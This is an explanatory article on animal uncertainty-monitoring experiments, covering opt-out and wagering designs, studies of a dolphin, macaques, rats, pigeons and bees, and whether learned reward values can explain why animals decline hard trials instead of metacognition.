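# Animal uncertainty-monitoring experiments and their first-order explanations

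## What is an uncertainty-monitoring experiment?

An uncertainty-monitoring experiment tests whether an animal treats questions it is likely to get wrong differently from questions it is likely to get right. The animal faces a series of trials, some easy and some very hard, each with correct and incorrect answers. It also has an extra option, which, depending on the experiment, is to skip a trial or to stake less on its answer. A monkey or a rat can't tell the experimenter how sure it is, as a person could, so the experimenter has to infer this from how the animal uses the extra option.

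The field dates from 1995, when a team led by the psychologist J. David Smith let a bottlenosed dolphin decline difficult judgements about tones. By 2009, when *Animal Metacognition* (Smith, Beran and colleagues) reviewed the results, researchers had also tested apes, capuchin monkeys, macaques, pigeons and rats. Much of the interest in these experiments comes from their link to *metacognition*, the monitoring or control of one's own cognitive processes. The standard human example, also used in Hampton's *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans*, is a student who skips the exam questions she is unsure of and returns to them later. Researchers have long disputed whether a monkey that skips a hard trial is doing the same sort of thing.

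### The opt-out design

The most common design gives the animal an *opt-out response*, which many researchers call the uncertainty response. The animal can use it to decline a trial, which avoids the penalty for an error but gives up the chance of the full reward. *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events* (Templer, Brown and Hampton, 2018) reports a fairly typical version, in which six monkeys used touch screens fixed to their home cages.

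The monkey started each trial by touching a green square when it was ready. Five photographs, drawn at random from a stock of 6,000, then appeared one after another, and the monkey touched each of them. Next, two of the five came back side by side, and the task was to pick the one that had appeared earlier. Before it could pick, the monkey had to choose either a tick to accept the test or a thumbs-down to decline it. If it accepted and picked correctly, it got two food pellets. If it accepted and picked wrongly, it got no food and had to sit through a time-out with a blank screen. If it declined, the test ended and it always got one pellet.

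On a third of the trials the thumbs-down was missing and the monkey had to take the test. These forced trials show the monkey's baseline accuracy when it cannot avoid the test. The experimenters varied difficulty by changing how far apart the two test pictures had been in the list. Pictures that had followed one another directly were hard to put in order, and pictures from opposite ends of the list were easy.

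Other laboratories vary the details. Declining may bring a small sure reward, as here, or a new and easier trial, as it did for the dolphin. Smith and colleagues worry about the sure reward, because food can make the decline button attractive regardless of what the animal knows. The timing of the option also matters. If the animal can answer or decline at the same moment, it may decline simply because no answer attracts it strongly enough for it to answer first, an explanation that researchers call *response competition*. Templer and colleagues guarded against this by keeping the pictures unresponsive until the monkey had accepted the trial. According to *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes*, animals typically need many hundreds of trials before they use the option strategically, which gives them many chances to learn which situations bring little reward.

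### Two criteria

Jozefowiez, Staddon and Cerutti, in *Metacognition in animals*, set out the two results that researchers usually ask for before they credit an animal with metacognition:

- The animal declines more often as the task gets harder.
- The animal is more accurate on trials it chose to take than on trials it was forced to take. This is the *chosen-forced advantage*.

An invented example shows the reason for the second. Suppose a session has 50 easy trials, on which a monkey is right 95% of the time, and 50 hard ones, on which it is right 55% of the time. If it has to answer every trial, it scores 75%. If it declines 40 of the hard trials and none of the easy ones, it answers 60 and gets about 53 right, or 88%. A monkey that declines at random will score about 75% on the trials it takes, however often it declines.

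Templer's monkeys met both criteria. They declined less often as the gap between the pictures grew and their accuracy rose, and they did better on chosen tests than on forced ones. An animal can show the first result without the second, though. Jozefowiez and colleagues note that pigeons decline more when a discrimination is hard or when they have had to remember something for longer, but are no more accurate on the trials they choose to take than on forced ones.

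Hampton's broader version requires a primary behaviour that can be right or wrong, variation in how well the animal does it, a separate behaviour that might reflect monitoring, and a check that this second behaviour correlates with performance. He cautions that an animal that meets these conditions has shown a correlation between its accuracy and its choices, which many different mechanisms could produce. Most of the later argument depends on this point.

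### Confidence wagering

In *confidence wagering*, the animal answers first and then bets on its answer. Kornell, Son and Terrace, in *Transfer of Metacognitive Skills and Hint Seeking in Monkeys*, worked with rhesus macaques that had already learned to make such bets. The Association for Psychological Science's *Monkeys’ Ability to Reflect on their Thoughts May Have Implications for Infants* describes the procedure. A monkey saw a photograph and, a little later, had to pick it out from a set. It then chose between two icons. With the high-risk icon, it gained three tokens if its answer had been right and lost three if it had been wrong. The low-risk icon earned it one token either way. The tokens went into a bank on the screen, and the monkey got food once it had collected enough. The monkeys tended to bet high after correct answers and low after errors.

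This design needs no forced trials, because the animal answers every question and the experimenter can compare accuracy under high and low bets directly. It also removes response competition, because the animal answers before it bets. Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2024), in *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, list the removal of response competition among the design's main advantages and heavy training among its drawbacks. Animals can also bet time instead of food or tokens. In *Time-sensitive prefrontal involvement in associating confidence with task performance illustrates metacognitive introspection*, the longer each of four monkeys was prepared to wait for a possible reward, the more likely its answer was to be correct.

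### Why declining can pay

An animal does better by declining only when its chance of being right is low enough, and how low depends on the payoffs. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, an error costs two, and declining leaves the score unchanged. (The zero is realistic: *Uncertainty Monitoring by Young Children in a Computerized Task* describes monkey experiments in which declining brought neither reward nor punishment.) If *p* is the chance of being right, the average value of answering is

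*p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × 2 = 3*p* − 2.

The expected score for answering is zero when *p*, the probability of a correct answer, is two thirds, so answering is better than declining only when *p* is higher than that. An animal guessing between two options has a *p* of one half and loses half a point per trial on average. Over a session of 50 easy trials (*p* = 0.95) and 50 pure guesses, an animal that always answers can expect 17.5 points, while one that declines only the guesses can expect 42.5. An animal that declines every trial scores zero, so the option to decline helps an animal only if it uses it selectively.

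The token game happens to have the same break-even point. A high bet is worth 3*p* − 3(1 − *p*), or 6*p* − 3, on average, and a low bet is always worth 1, so the two are equal when *p* is two thirds.

In Templer's experiment, an accepted test is worth 2*p* pellets on average and a declined one is worth 1. Even a monkey that is guessing between two pictures has a *p* of one half, so the pellets alone give it no reason to decline. Something else must lead it to decline. It could be the time-out, which uses up time in which the monkey could be earning, or risk aversion, the preference for a sure amount over a gamble with the same average. Jozefowiez and colleagues had to assume risk aversion to explain why rats decline at all in a task where the sure reward was half the full one.

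In *When does metacognition evolve in the opt-out paradigm?*, Watson (2024) gives a general rule for tasks with no penalty for errors. An animal should take the test if its chance of success multiplied by the reward for success exceeds the fixed reward for opting out. If the reward for success is four times the fixed reward, the animal should take any test it has more than a one-in-four chance of passing. Experimenters must therefore work out which choice the rewards favour before they interpret a low rate of opting out as a lack of insight.

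### Noise and a criterion

This arithmetic doesn't explain how an animal could arrive at anything like *p*. Signal detection theory, a standard account of decisions made on unreliable evidence, offers one explanation, which requires two ideas.

Suppose a monkey must judge whether a patch of dots is sparse or dense. Its senses add random variation, or *noise*, so the same patch can give a different impression each time, scattered around the true value. The monkey presses "dense" if the impression falls above a cut-off, called the *criterion*, and "sparse" otherwise. Errors happen when noise moves an impression to the wrong side of the criterion. If the noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation (its typical size) of one unit, a patch whose true value is two units above the criterion will look dense about 98% of the time, a patch one unit above about 84% of the time, and a patch exactly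 on the criterion half the time.

If the monkey also has a decline button and presses it whenever its impression lands within half a unit of the criterion, it will decline about 6% of the time for the patch two units away and about 24% of the time for the patch one unit away. When it does answer for the nearer patch, it will be right on about 91% of trials, up from 84% when it has no choice. It therefore declines more often on harder patches, and is more accurate when it chooses to answer than when it is forced to, even with the same patch. Its rule depends only on how dense the patch looked. Jozefowiez and colleagues built a fuller model of this kind, in which the animal picks the response with the highest expected payoff given its noisy impression, and that model also satisfies both criteria.

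### Representing the world and representing one's mind

The sentence "the left line is longer" is about the lines, and an animal could represent that without any notion that it has a mind. "I am unsure whether the left line is longer" is about the animal's own mental state. A representation about a mental state is called a *metarepresentation*.

A *first-order explanation* of declining uses only representations of the world, the available actions and their likely outcomes, without metarepresentation. To decline, it would be enough for a monkey to represent that a patch looks middling and that pressing either of the other buttons tends to go badly with middling patches. Subias and colleagues report the psychologist Josef Perner's point that it is hard to tell from behaviour whether an animal is merely uncertain or also knows that it is uncertain.

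First-order explanations need not rely on conditioning. In *Two Concepts of Metacognition*, the philosopher Peter Carruthers agrees with Smith that associative learning explains the primate results badly, but he sees no need to invoke metarepresentation. On his account, the monkey may rehearse an action, appraise it as unlikely to succeed, and be put off by it. Carruthers also complains that researchers use "metacognition" for both the executive control of one's own thinking and the representation of one's own mental states. The broad definition, monitoring or control, covers both and leaves open whether control without self-representation should be called metacognition.

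Watson notes that his model's results would probably be the same if the simulated animals were estimating the size of the reward instead of their own chance of success, although that would be less clearly metacognition. The expected payoff is the product of the two, so a choice that tracks the payoff is not enough to show which one the animal was estimating.

### Morgan's canon

Comparative psychologists have an old rule for cases like this, known as Morgan's canon. In the late nineteenth century, C. Lloyd Morgan held that nobody should attribute an action to a "higher psychical faculty" if a lower one can account for it. Smith and colleagues, who argue for animal metacognition, accept that this tradition places a heavy burden of proof on them and that few claims are more open to challenge under the canon. If the canon worked as a tie-breaker, first-order explanations would be preferred to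 metacognitive ones whenever the data fitted both.

Heyes (2012), in *Simple minds*, argues that it does not work that way. She discusses cooperation in chimpanzees and defends associative learning as the rival explanation, but her argument also applies to uncertainty monitoring. First, Morgan's justification was faulty. He thought that evolution could give a species a lower faculty without a higher one but never the reverse. As the philosopher Elliott Sober pointed out, Morgan's own account of how faculties vary between species allows both.

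Later attempts to rescue the canon have not gone much better. One argues that sophisticated processes need large brains that use a lot of energy, so we should expect evolution to produce them rarely. That may be true of some species, but the same style of reasoning favours the higher explanation when an animal has a large brain or close relatives that clearly have the ability in question. Rhesus monkeys are related to humans, but not closely, so evolutionary reasoning does not easily settle which explanation fits them.

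Simplicity is the other obvious defence, but an explanation can be simple in many ways. It may be easy to understand, have few adjustable parameters, or put little load on memory. Morgan himself did not think simplicity was the right test, partly because explanations in human terms are often the simplest to give. Heyes also cites Sober's finding that an account that includes beliefs about beliefs can have fewer adjustable parameters than one that includes only beliefs about the world. Similarly, a first-order account of declining that needs a separately learned cue for every new task may be more complicated than an account with one internal signal of uncertainty for all tasks.

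Heyes concludes that researchers should always consider associative learning as an explanation but never assume it by default. They have to spell out that explanation and its rival until the two predict different behaviour, and then test those predictions. Hampton describes one such test. If a monkey declines certain pictures because they have often led to time-outs, it should have trouble with new pictures until it has learned about those too. If it immediately picks out the hard trials among new pictures, the old pictures cannot have been controlling its choices. Even then, it might be relying on a cue available in every task, such as its own hesitation between the two answers, and a monkey can react to its hesitation without representing itself as unsure.

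## What did dolphins, monkeys and rats do when a discrimination was too hard?

### The dolphin

Natua, a bottlenosed dolphin and the field's first subject, visibly hesitated when the discrimination was hard. In the 1995 experiment, he heard a tone on each trial and pressed a "High" paddle if it was 2,100 hertz or a "Low" paddle if it was lower. Tones far below 2,100 hertz were easy. The experimenters then moved the low tones closer to 2,100 until Natua could hardly hear the difference. Researchers use the same method with people to find a *threshold*, the point at which they begin to confuse two stimuli. Smith (2003), in *Why Cognitive Psychologists Should Know Comparative Psychology*, considers it a strength of animal research that it forces the experimenter to reduce metacognition to something behavioural, perceptual and nonverbal.

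Natua also had a third paddle. Pressing it earned him nothing directly, but it replaced the current trial with an easy one. Smith et al. (2019) put his threshold at about 2,080 hertz, only 1% below the high tone, and report that he used the third paddle most for tones around that point. People who took a similar test also skipped few trials, mostly those with tones near their threshold.

The dolphin also moved differently on difficult trials. When a tone was easy, he swam to his paddle so fast that his bow wave soaked the electronic switches. On other trials he swam slowly, waggled his head or worked his jaw. Four observers rated this behaviour on video recordings of four sessions. The experimenters then ran a factor analysis, a statistical method that picks out ratings that rise and fall together, and found that slowing, wavering and hesitating formed a single group. These behaviours peaked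 at his threshold, as did his use of the third paddle.

The two measures support each other, since nobody had rewarded Natua for wavering. They don't show whether he pressed the third paddle because he sensed his own wavering, or whether a tone near 2,080 hertz separately caused both. Pressing the paddle also brought an easy trial next, with an almost certain reward, which could have made the paddle attractive in itself. On its own, that attraction should have made him press it at every pitch. It could still explain the pattern if the other two paddles became less attractive near the threshold, which is the response competition that worries critics. Because the experiment tested only one dolphin, it can't show how common the behaviour is among dolphins.

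### Macaques and dots

In 1997 Smith's team ran a visual version of the test with rhesus macaques. The monkeys saw a box of lit dots on a screen and moved a cursor to classify it as dense or sparse. A box of 2,950 dots counted as dense, and a box with fewer counted as sparse. As with the tones, the difficulty came from boxes that were nearly dense. According to the University at Buffalo's *New Research Finds Some Animals Know Their Cognitive Limits* (2003), an animal in the team's tests that completed a trial earned a reward if it was right and got a time-out if it was wrong.

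To decline a trial, a monkey moved the cursor to a star at the bottom of the screen. This brought no food, but the next trial started at once. According to Science News' *Unsure Minds*, the monkeys began to look at the screen longer and seem uneasy once a box held about 2,600 dots. Between 2,600 and 3,000 dots, they usually chose the star.

Declining hard boxes earns the monkey more pellets per minute here because it avoids time-outs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a trial takes 5 seconds and a time-out 20, and that easy boxes, which the monkey gets right 95% of the time, alternate with hard boxes, on which it guesses and is right half the time. If it answers everything, it earns 1.45 pellets every 21 seconds, or about 4.1 a minute. If it spends 5 seconds declining each hard box, it earns 0.95 pellets every 11 seconds, or about 5.2 a minute.

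Eight people played the same game for money, and their responses followed the same pattern. Smith's group relies heavily on this comparison. People who decline a hard box say they did so because they felt unsure. Macaques are fairly close relatives of humans and produced the same curve on the same task, so it is reasonable to suspect a similar cause. But the curve shows only how often a subject makes each response at each level of difficulty, and two quite different processes can produce the same frequencies. Instructions may also have helped the people. Smith notes that in a later memory experiment, the human volunteers were explicitly told to use the uncertainty response when in doubt, while the monkeys had to learn its purpose by using it.

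### What a response curve looks like

A macaque called Murph produced a clear example of the curve in a 2013 experiment. *Formal models in animal-metacognition research* (Smith, Zakrzewski and Church, 2015) describes the experiment in detail. Murph completed about 3,000 trials with boxes at 60 levels of density, where levels 1 to 30 counted as sparse and 31 to 60 as dense. He got food for a correct answer and a time-out for a wrong one. If he declined a trial, he got no feedback on it and the next one appeared.

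A graph of how often he made each response at each density has three lines. The "sparse" line starts high on the left and falls towards the middle, and the "dense" line rises from the middle to the right. The line for declining is a hump between them, highest near levels 30 and 31, where sparse turns into dense and he made most of his mistakes.

The hump in Murph's curve would have sloping sides even if he used fixed cutoffs to decide when to decline. As in the signal detection example, a monkey that declines whenever its noisy impression falls within a fixed middle band will decline less and less often as the boxes move away from the middle. A gradual curve like Murph's therefore doesn't show that the animal has a graded feeling of doubt.

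Murph's curve can't show whether he was more accurate on trials he chose to take than on trials he was forced to take, because he could decline any trial. It also can't rule out response competition, because all three responses were available at once while the box was on the screen, as in the 1997 task.

### Same or different

In the dot task, nearly dense boxes were always hard to classify, so a monkey might have learned to avoid boxes that looked like that. In the same year, Shields, Smith and Washburn had macaques judge whether two patches of dots had the same density or different densities. They made the task harder by shrinking the difference between the patches, so a given density could appear in an easy pair on one trial and a hard pair on the next. The monkeys still declined trials mostly when the difference was close to the smallest they could detect, and people behaved much the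 same way.

Smith and colleagues count this among the experiments that answer the worry about error-prone stimuli, because the task requires judging a relation rather than a particular stimulus. It does answer the simplest version of the worry, since a monkey that had only learned to avoid boxes with about 2,800 dots could not have used that rule here. But a monkey can also see how much two patches differ, and small differences had often led to time-outs. The monkey could have learned to avoid pairs that looked almost alike, which is a more abstract rule but still one about the patches.

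### Rats and the length of a noise

In 2007, Allison Foote and Jonathon Crystal adapted the design of Hampton's memory experiments on monkeys to test rats. The rat heard a burst of noise and had to judge whether it was short or long. The noise lasted for one of eight durations from 2 to 8 seconds, each about 22% longer than the one before. The four durations up to 3.62 seconds counted as short, and the four from 4.42 seconds up counted as long. The noises of 3.62 and 4.42 seconds were the hardest to classify.

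Crystal (2019), in *Comparative Approaches to Metacognition*, describes what came next. Two holes lit up in the wall. If the rat poked its nose into one of them, two levers appeared, one for "short" and one for "long". The correct lever earned six pellets and the wrong one earned none. If the rat poked its nose into the other hole, it skipped the test and got three pellets. On about a third of trials only the first hole lit up and the rat had to take the test. Unlike Natua and Murph, then, the rats made their decision before they could give an answer, and the experimenters could compare chosen trials with forced ones. (Foote's own account, Foote (2010), in *Play It Again*, gives the reward for declining as one pellet in the text and three in a diagram. Crystal gives three.)

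Foote and Crystal reported that three of their eight rats met both criteria. These three declined more as the durations approached the middle, and their accuracy fell more steeply on forced tests than on tests they had chosen. The other five took the test 97.8% of the time on average. Foote and Crystal concluded that these five had not learned what the two holes did, and counted them as evidence neither for nor against metacognition.

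A blogger at Putanumonit suggests in *Metacognition in the Rat* (2022), a post with the same title as the original paper, that the three rats that declined tests perhaps did so because they disliked risk. Declining earned half the full reward, as it did for the monkeys that judged the order of photographs, so any rat that could hear even a slight difference would earn more, on average, by taking every test. The three rats that declined therefore gave up food, and the five that the experimenters set aside may have understood the payoffs.

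The blogger also reads the figures for the three remaining rats off the published charts. One declined about 15% of the hardest tests and none of the easiest. Another declined about 70% of the hardest and 40% of the easiest, and the third about 45% and 20%. All three declined the hardest tests more often, as predicted, but two of them also declined many tests that they were almost certain to pass.

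By the blogger's reading of the charts, the rats got about 75% of the hardest tests right when they had chosen to take them and slightly under 50% when they had no choice. This was true even of a rat that seldom declined, and skipping so few tests can't produce so large a gap. Suppose a rat declines 15% of the hardest tests and gets 75% of the rest right. If forced tests differ only in the missing option, it should score at least 64% on them (0.85 × 0.75), even if it would have failed every test it declined. If it would have guessed on those tests, the figure is 71%. Either the rats did worse because the missing hole threw them off, or the small number of trials produced a misleading figure. In both cases, part of the rats' advantage on chosen tests would have nothing to do with knowing which tests to skip.

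The blogger thinks the rats sorted the noises into short, medium and long, pressing one lever for short and the other for long, and declining for medium. This explains why a rat would sometimes decline a fairly easy noise, since it could mistake a short noise for a medium one far more easily than for a long one. But the puzzle remains, because a rat that declines "medium" noises and guesses when it can't decline them should also score about 71% on forced tests in the example above.

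Foote and Crystal ran a second experiment, which Foote described in her dissertation. On some trials, a rat could choose to hear the noise again before classifying it. On others, it had to hear the noise again or had to answer straight away. An animal sometimes does well and sometimes badly on the same stimulus, perhaps because its attention drifts. If a rat can tell when it is doing badly, it will choose to repeat the noise at those moments. Its accuracy on hard noises should then be higher after forced repeats, which come at good and bad moments alike, than after chosen ones, which come mostly at bad moments. Foote reported that pattern in 2010 and concluded that rats have metacognition. By the time she and Crystal published the experiment in 2012, they were much more doubtful. Fewer than half of the rats showed the pattern, and the rats were no more likely to ask for a repeat when the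 noise was hard. They concluded that the new results called the earlier findings into question. Crystal has since said that the case he and Foote made in 2007 is undermined by models without metacognition, which can produce results that meet both of the standard criteria.

Other laboratories have had some success with rats on different tasks. For instance, Templer, Lee and Preston found that nine rats did better on odour-memory tests they had chosen to take than on tests they had to take.

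### Pigeons, crows and bees

Researchers have tested pigeons about as thoroughly as rats, with weaker results. Qu, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty monitoring and information seeking in non-primate animals*, trace the chosen-forced comparison to an undergraduate thesis by Teller in 1989 and a pigeon experiment by Inman and Shettleworth in 1999. Inman and Shettleworth thought their birds might show signs of metacognition, but according to Crystal, later work by Sutton and Shettleworth raised doubts about that. Smith has emphasized the contrast with the dolphin Natua, since pigeons in several studies had shown no comparable ability by 2009. Capuchin monkeys, though they are primates, also made little use of the opt-out response until experimenters raised the risk of error.

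Qu and colleagues pooled the results of 11 opt-out studies on rats, pigeons, large-billed crows and honeybees in a meta-analysis. They excluded Natua because variation between individuals can't be estimated from a single animal. For each species, they calculated the chosen-forced advantage and the difference between how often the animals declined the hardest trials and how often they declined the easiest. The table gives both in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The numbers of animals are totals across the included studies.

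| Species | Studies | Animals | Chosen-forced advantage | Extra declining on the hardest trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rats | 5 | 21 | 10.4 (5.2 to 15.5) | 29.0 (6.9 to 51.2)* |
| Pigeons | 4 | 21 | 2.5 (−2.8 to 7.8) | 29.5 (6.7 to 52.3) |
| Honeybees | 1 | 10 | 8.1 (−3.2 to 19.4) | 13.1 (−114.8 to 141.0) |
| Large-billed crows | 1 | 3 | 1.0 (−9.2 to 11.2) | 38.0 (−17.2 to 93.2) |

*From four of the five studies.

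The pigeons and rats both declined more often on hard trials, by almost the same amount, but only the rats were clearly more accurate on the tests they chose. Pigeons could produce their result by declining more often when the task looks hard, without picking out the particular trials they were going to get wrong. We can conclude very little from the figures for bees and crows. The bees' interval for declining extends beyond 100 points in both directions, though two percentages can't differ by more than 100 points.

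Pooled across all four species, animals were 6 percentage points (2.8 to 9.2) more accurate on trials they chose to take than on forced trials, and they declined the hardest trials about 30 points more often than the easiest. Qu and colleagues conclude that the species they studied can monitor uncertainty, but they accept that associative learning or another low-level process could explain the results. Their conclusion is therefore better read as a claim about behaviour.

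The results also varied widely between studies, and more than 90% of that variation reflected real differences rather than chance. Species did not explain it, because the gap between rats and pigeons was not statistically significant. The table is therefore weak evidence that rats are better at this than pigeons. The kind of task mattered more. The chosen-forced advantage was 8.8 points in perceptual tasks, where the animal judged something like a sound or a shape, and 1.8 points in memory tasks, with an interval that included zero. This difference was significant, and it is a problem for a metacognitive interpretation because perceptual tasks are the ones in which an animal can most easily learn to avoid a particular stimulus.

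There are also reasons to be careful with the pooled figures. The analysis included only three of the rats from Foote and Crystal's study, so the rats' average leaves out the five that seldom declined. It also left out two unpublished studies from 1989, one on six rats and one on six pigeons, because the data were not available. Qu's group tested for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results, and found no sign of it, but with 11 small studies the test would probably miss all but a severe bias.

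Some animals also used the opt-out response in new situations. In one set of experiments, five out of six pigeons and two out of three bantams used it appropriately with new stimuli at least once. Four out of ten bees transferred it to a new task. "At least once" is a low bar, and Qu's group left these tests out of the pooled figures, but they show that some of the birds and bees were doing more than reacting to the exact stimuli they had trained on.

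Qu and colleagues also reviewed experiments in which an animal can look for missing information before it chooses, for example by peering into a tube to see where food is. All five ravens succeeded at least once, as did about 85% of scrub jays, 82% of rats and 64% of pigeons, but only 38% of dogs and neither of the two horses did. The overall statistical test compared these rates with an expected success rate of zero, so a few successes in any species would have been enough to pass it. The differences between species are more informative than the test, but they may reflect how naturally each animal searches for food as much as what it knows about its own knowledge.

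### A difficult stimulus with a history of error

Critics of animal metacognition don't dispute that Natua and the macaques declined selectively. The animals used the extra button where they were most likely to be wrong, not whenever they felt like a break, and the limits of each animal's own hearing or sight determined where that was. An animal with sharper hearing than Natua's would presumably have declined most often at a pitch closer to 2,100 hertz. Any explanation has to account for this match between declining and the animal's own limits.

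Ordinary learning could account for this behaviour. In all these experiments, the experimenter makes an animal uncertain by showing it a stimulus that is hard to classify. The same stimulus leads the animal to answer wrongly, and it loses food or time when it does. Smith and colleagues, who favour a metacognitive interpretation, accept that this makes the two explanations hard to separate. An animal that has been punished often enough after a certain kind of stimulus may learn to avoid answering it, as it would avoid a food that had made it ill.

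Murph could have learned that boxes of middling density were bad ones to answer without ever registering that he was unsure about them. If his 3,000 trials were spread evenly, he saw each of the 60 density levels about 50 times, and the middle ten about 500 times in total. When he answered on those trials, he was often wrong and found out immediately. When he declined, no time-out followed. Natua could have learned the same about tones near 2,080 hertz, and the rats about noises that lasted around four seconds. Each animal would have its worst record on the stimuli it found hardest, and which stimuli those were would depend on its own eyesight or hearing. A learned aversion would therefore follow the animal's limits just as closely as a sense of uncertainty would. A model that includes only reward histories and perceptual noise fits Murph's curve closely.

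## Can learned reward values explain why animals decline hard trials?

Critics of animal metacognition have built several simulated animals that learn only how much reward each response tends to bring. Smith's own group has done the same to find out how seriously to take the objection.

### The response-strength model

A simulated monkey does Murph's task, which has 60 levels of density. Its perception is noisy, so a box at level 28 may look like level 25 on one trial and level 32 on the next. Each of its three responses has a *response strength*, which is how attractive past rewards and errors have made it. On every trial the monkey makes whichever response is strongest at the level it perceives.

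The strength of "sparse" is highest at level 1, where pressing it has nearly always earned food, and falls towards the middle levels, where errors and time-outs are more common. The strength of "dense" falls in the same way from level 60 towards the middle. Declining has a low strength, which is the same at every level because its consequence is always the same.

Suppose the strength of each answer is exp(−0.1*d*), where *d* is the distance in levels from its own end of the scale, and declining has a constant strength of 0.08. The strength of "sparse" is then 1 at level 1, about 0.41 at level 10, 0.15 at level 20 and 0.055 at level 30. It drops below the flat line where

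exp(−0.1*d*) = 0.08, or *d* = ln(12.5) / 0.1 ≈ 25.3.

The crossing points are 25.3 levels in from each end, at 26.3 and 34.7, so the monkey declines whenever it perceives a level from 27 to 34.

The table shows what this monkey does if its perceptual noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of four levels. On forced trials, it picks the stronger of the two answers.

| True level of the box | Trials declined | Accuracy when forced | Accuracy when it chose to answer |
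|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 24 | 28% | 95% | over 99% |
| 28 | 62% | 73% | 88% |
| 30 | 71% | 55% | 60% |

The monkey meets both of the standard criteria for metacognition, although the model contains nothing about its knowledge or its chance of being right.

### The same monkey with two criteria

Signal detection theory describes the same animal differently. A second, hypothetical monkey has the same noise but no response strengths and no record of time-outs. It has two criteria, 26.3 and 34.7, and it answers "sparse" below the first, answers "dense" above the second, and declines in between. Given the same impression, both monkeys always press the same button. Researchers who favour metacognition interpret the band between the criteria as where the animal has low confidence.

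Raising the value of declining in the first model widens the range of declined trials, just as moving the criteria apart does in the second. At a value of 0.12, the first monkey declines between 22.2 and 38.8. At 0.05 it never declines, because the strength of the stronger answer never falls below about 0.052.

If the strongest response always wins, only the points where the curves cross affect behaviour. The two numbers in the response-strength model then act as a single parameter, and the monkey's choices cannot determine both. For example, the curves would cross at the same places if the strengths fell half as fast, at 0.05 per level, and declining were worth 0.283.

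### The behavioural economic model

The strengths in that example are invented. In their behavioural economic model, Jozefowiez and colleagues derive response strengths from the amount of food at stake. They assume that an animal learns the average reward for each response at each perceived intensity and then makes the response with the highest average.

Take one of Foote and Crystal's rats, which had to classify noises as short or long. If a noise seems to have lasted *x* seconds, the payoff for pressing "long" is the probability that the noise really was long, multiplied by the reward. Bayes' theorem gives that probability:

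P(long | *x*) = P(long) × P(*x* | long) / P(*x*).

The rat can learn roughly the right value without this calculation by keeping a running average of what "long" has earned whenever a noise seemed to last *x* seconds.

P(long | *x*) is the probability that the noise is long, given *x*. It is also the probability that the rat will be right if it presses "long", because in this task that response is correct exactly when the noise is long. A rat that estimates facts about noises and a rat that estimates its own chance of success would therefore get the same number, which is the main reason behaviour alone separates them so poorly.

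The model initially fails with the rats' actual rewards of six pellets and three, because taking every test earns the most pellets. Jozefowiez and colleagues fix this by assuming that the rats are risk-averse, with each extra pellet worth less than the one before. They raise every reward to a power *c*, and the best-fitting value is 0.46. Six pellets are then worth about 2.28 units and three are worth about 1.66, so declining is better whenever the chance of being right is below about 73%.

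To fit the model, they first set the amount of perceptual noise to match the rats' accuracy on forced tests, then adjusted *c* to match how often the rats declined. With the resulting values, and if all eight noises were equally common, a rat should decline when a noise seems to last between roughly 3.1 and 5.1 seconds.

The fit is decent, but the model underestimates how often the rats declined the easiest noises. It also predicts that the rats should be more accurate on chosen tests at every duration, whereas they were more accurate only on the hardest ones. Jozefowiez and colleagues note that their model looks more metacognitive than the rats do, but they consider the imperfect fit unimportant because they only wanted to show that a model without metacognition can meet both criteria.

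The model also produces a much smaller accuracy advantage than the one observed. With the fitted values, it is right on about 66% of the hardest noises when it chooses to answer and 60% when it has to. The gap that the Putanumonit blogger estimated from the charts was about four times as large. The model correctly predicts higher accuracy on chosen tests, but the rest of the gap probably has little to do with choosing which tests to skip.

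They also extended the model to memory tasks, in which an animal sees a picture, waits, and then has to pick it out. They treated forgetting as noise that grows with the wait. In their first version, the simulated animal declined more often as the wait got longer, but then less often, because a very noisy memory often lands outside the band for declining. Hampton's monkeys kept declining more. The model matched them once the simulated animal could also keep track of how long it had waited and learn separate payoffs for each wait. This addition is reasonable because animals are good at timing. It also suggests why pigeons decline more after long waits without becoming more accurate on the tests they take. They may be relying on how long they have waited and ignoring the memory. But the addition also shows how easily researchers can make a learning account fit a failed prediction by adding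 a cue.

### Paying an animal to decline

Smith's team built the response-strength model in 2008 partly to test its concern about rewarding animals for declining, as the rat study did. The team first used two criteria to simulate a "metacognitive" performance in the rats' task, then tested whether a simulated rat with a constant, food-based value for declining could reproduce it. The two performances differed by an average of 0.4 percentage points across 213 response proportions, and both showed the chosen-forced advantage.

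Some results from live animals also support this. In another study from Smith's laboratory, rats whose decline response earned nothing didn't use it on the hard trials. Six capuchin monkeys, shown boxes with varying densities of dots, readily used a "middle" response that earned food for the difficult boxes. The same monkeys hardly used an unrewarded decline response that replaced it. They could clearly tell which boxes were in the middle, so they had some other reason for rarely declining them, such as a lack of incentive.

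Smith's team therefore recommended an opt-out response that only ends the trial and starts the next one. Jozefowiez and colleagues find this puzzling. If a test pays 100 dollars for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one, and declining it also pays nothing, it makes sense to take it even if you know that you don't know the answer. An animal with full human metacognition would never decline either, so we couldn't infer that an animal lacks metacognition from its failure to decline.

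They are right about tests with no penalty for errors, but a penalty changes the incentives. In the experiment closest to the recommended design, two macaques judged whether an array had more or fewer dots than a reference value. An error brought a 20-second time-out, while declining led straight to the next trial. Crystal and Foote (2009), in an article also called *Metacognition in animals*, simulated these payoffs with a flat value for declining, which they varied from 0 to 1. Food per minute peaked at an intermediate value. A monkey sensitive to its rate of feeding could therefore learn how much to value declining, even though declining never earns a pellet directly. The macaques had also earned food in earlier experiments for moving the joystick in the direction of the decline icon.

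Smith's team was right that directly rewarding the opt-out response makes the data harder to interpret, but removing those rewards doesn't rule out the learning explanation. The response must still bring some benefit, because otherwise an animal would have no reason to use it, however much it knew about its own mind.

A flat value for declining also weakens the kind of test Hampton describes, in which the animal uses its opt-out response with new stimuli. Crystal and Foote point out that a flat value isn't tied to any stimulus, so the monkey can carry it over unchanged. If the monkey has already practised the new discrimination without the decline button, its response strengths for the two new answers will already be weaker for stimuli in the middle of the range, so it will decline the hard trials the first time the button appears.

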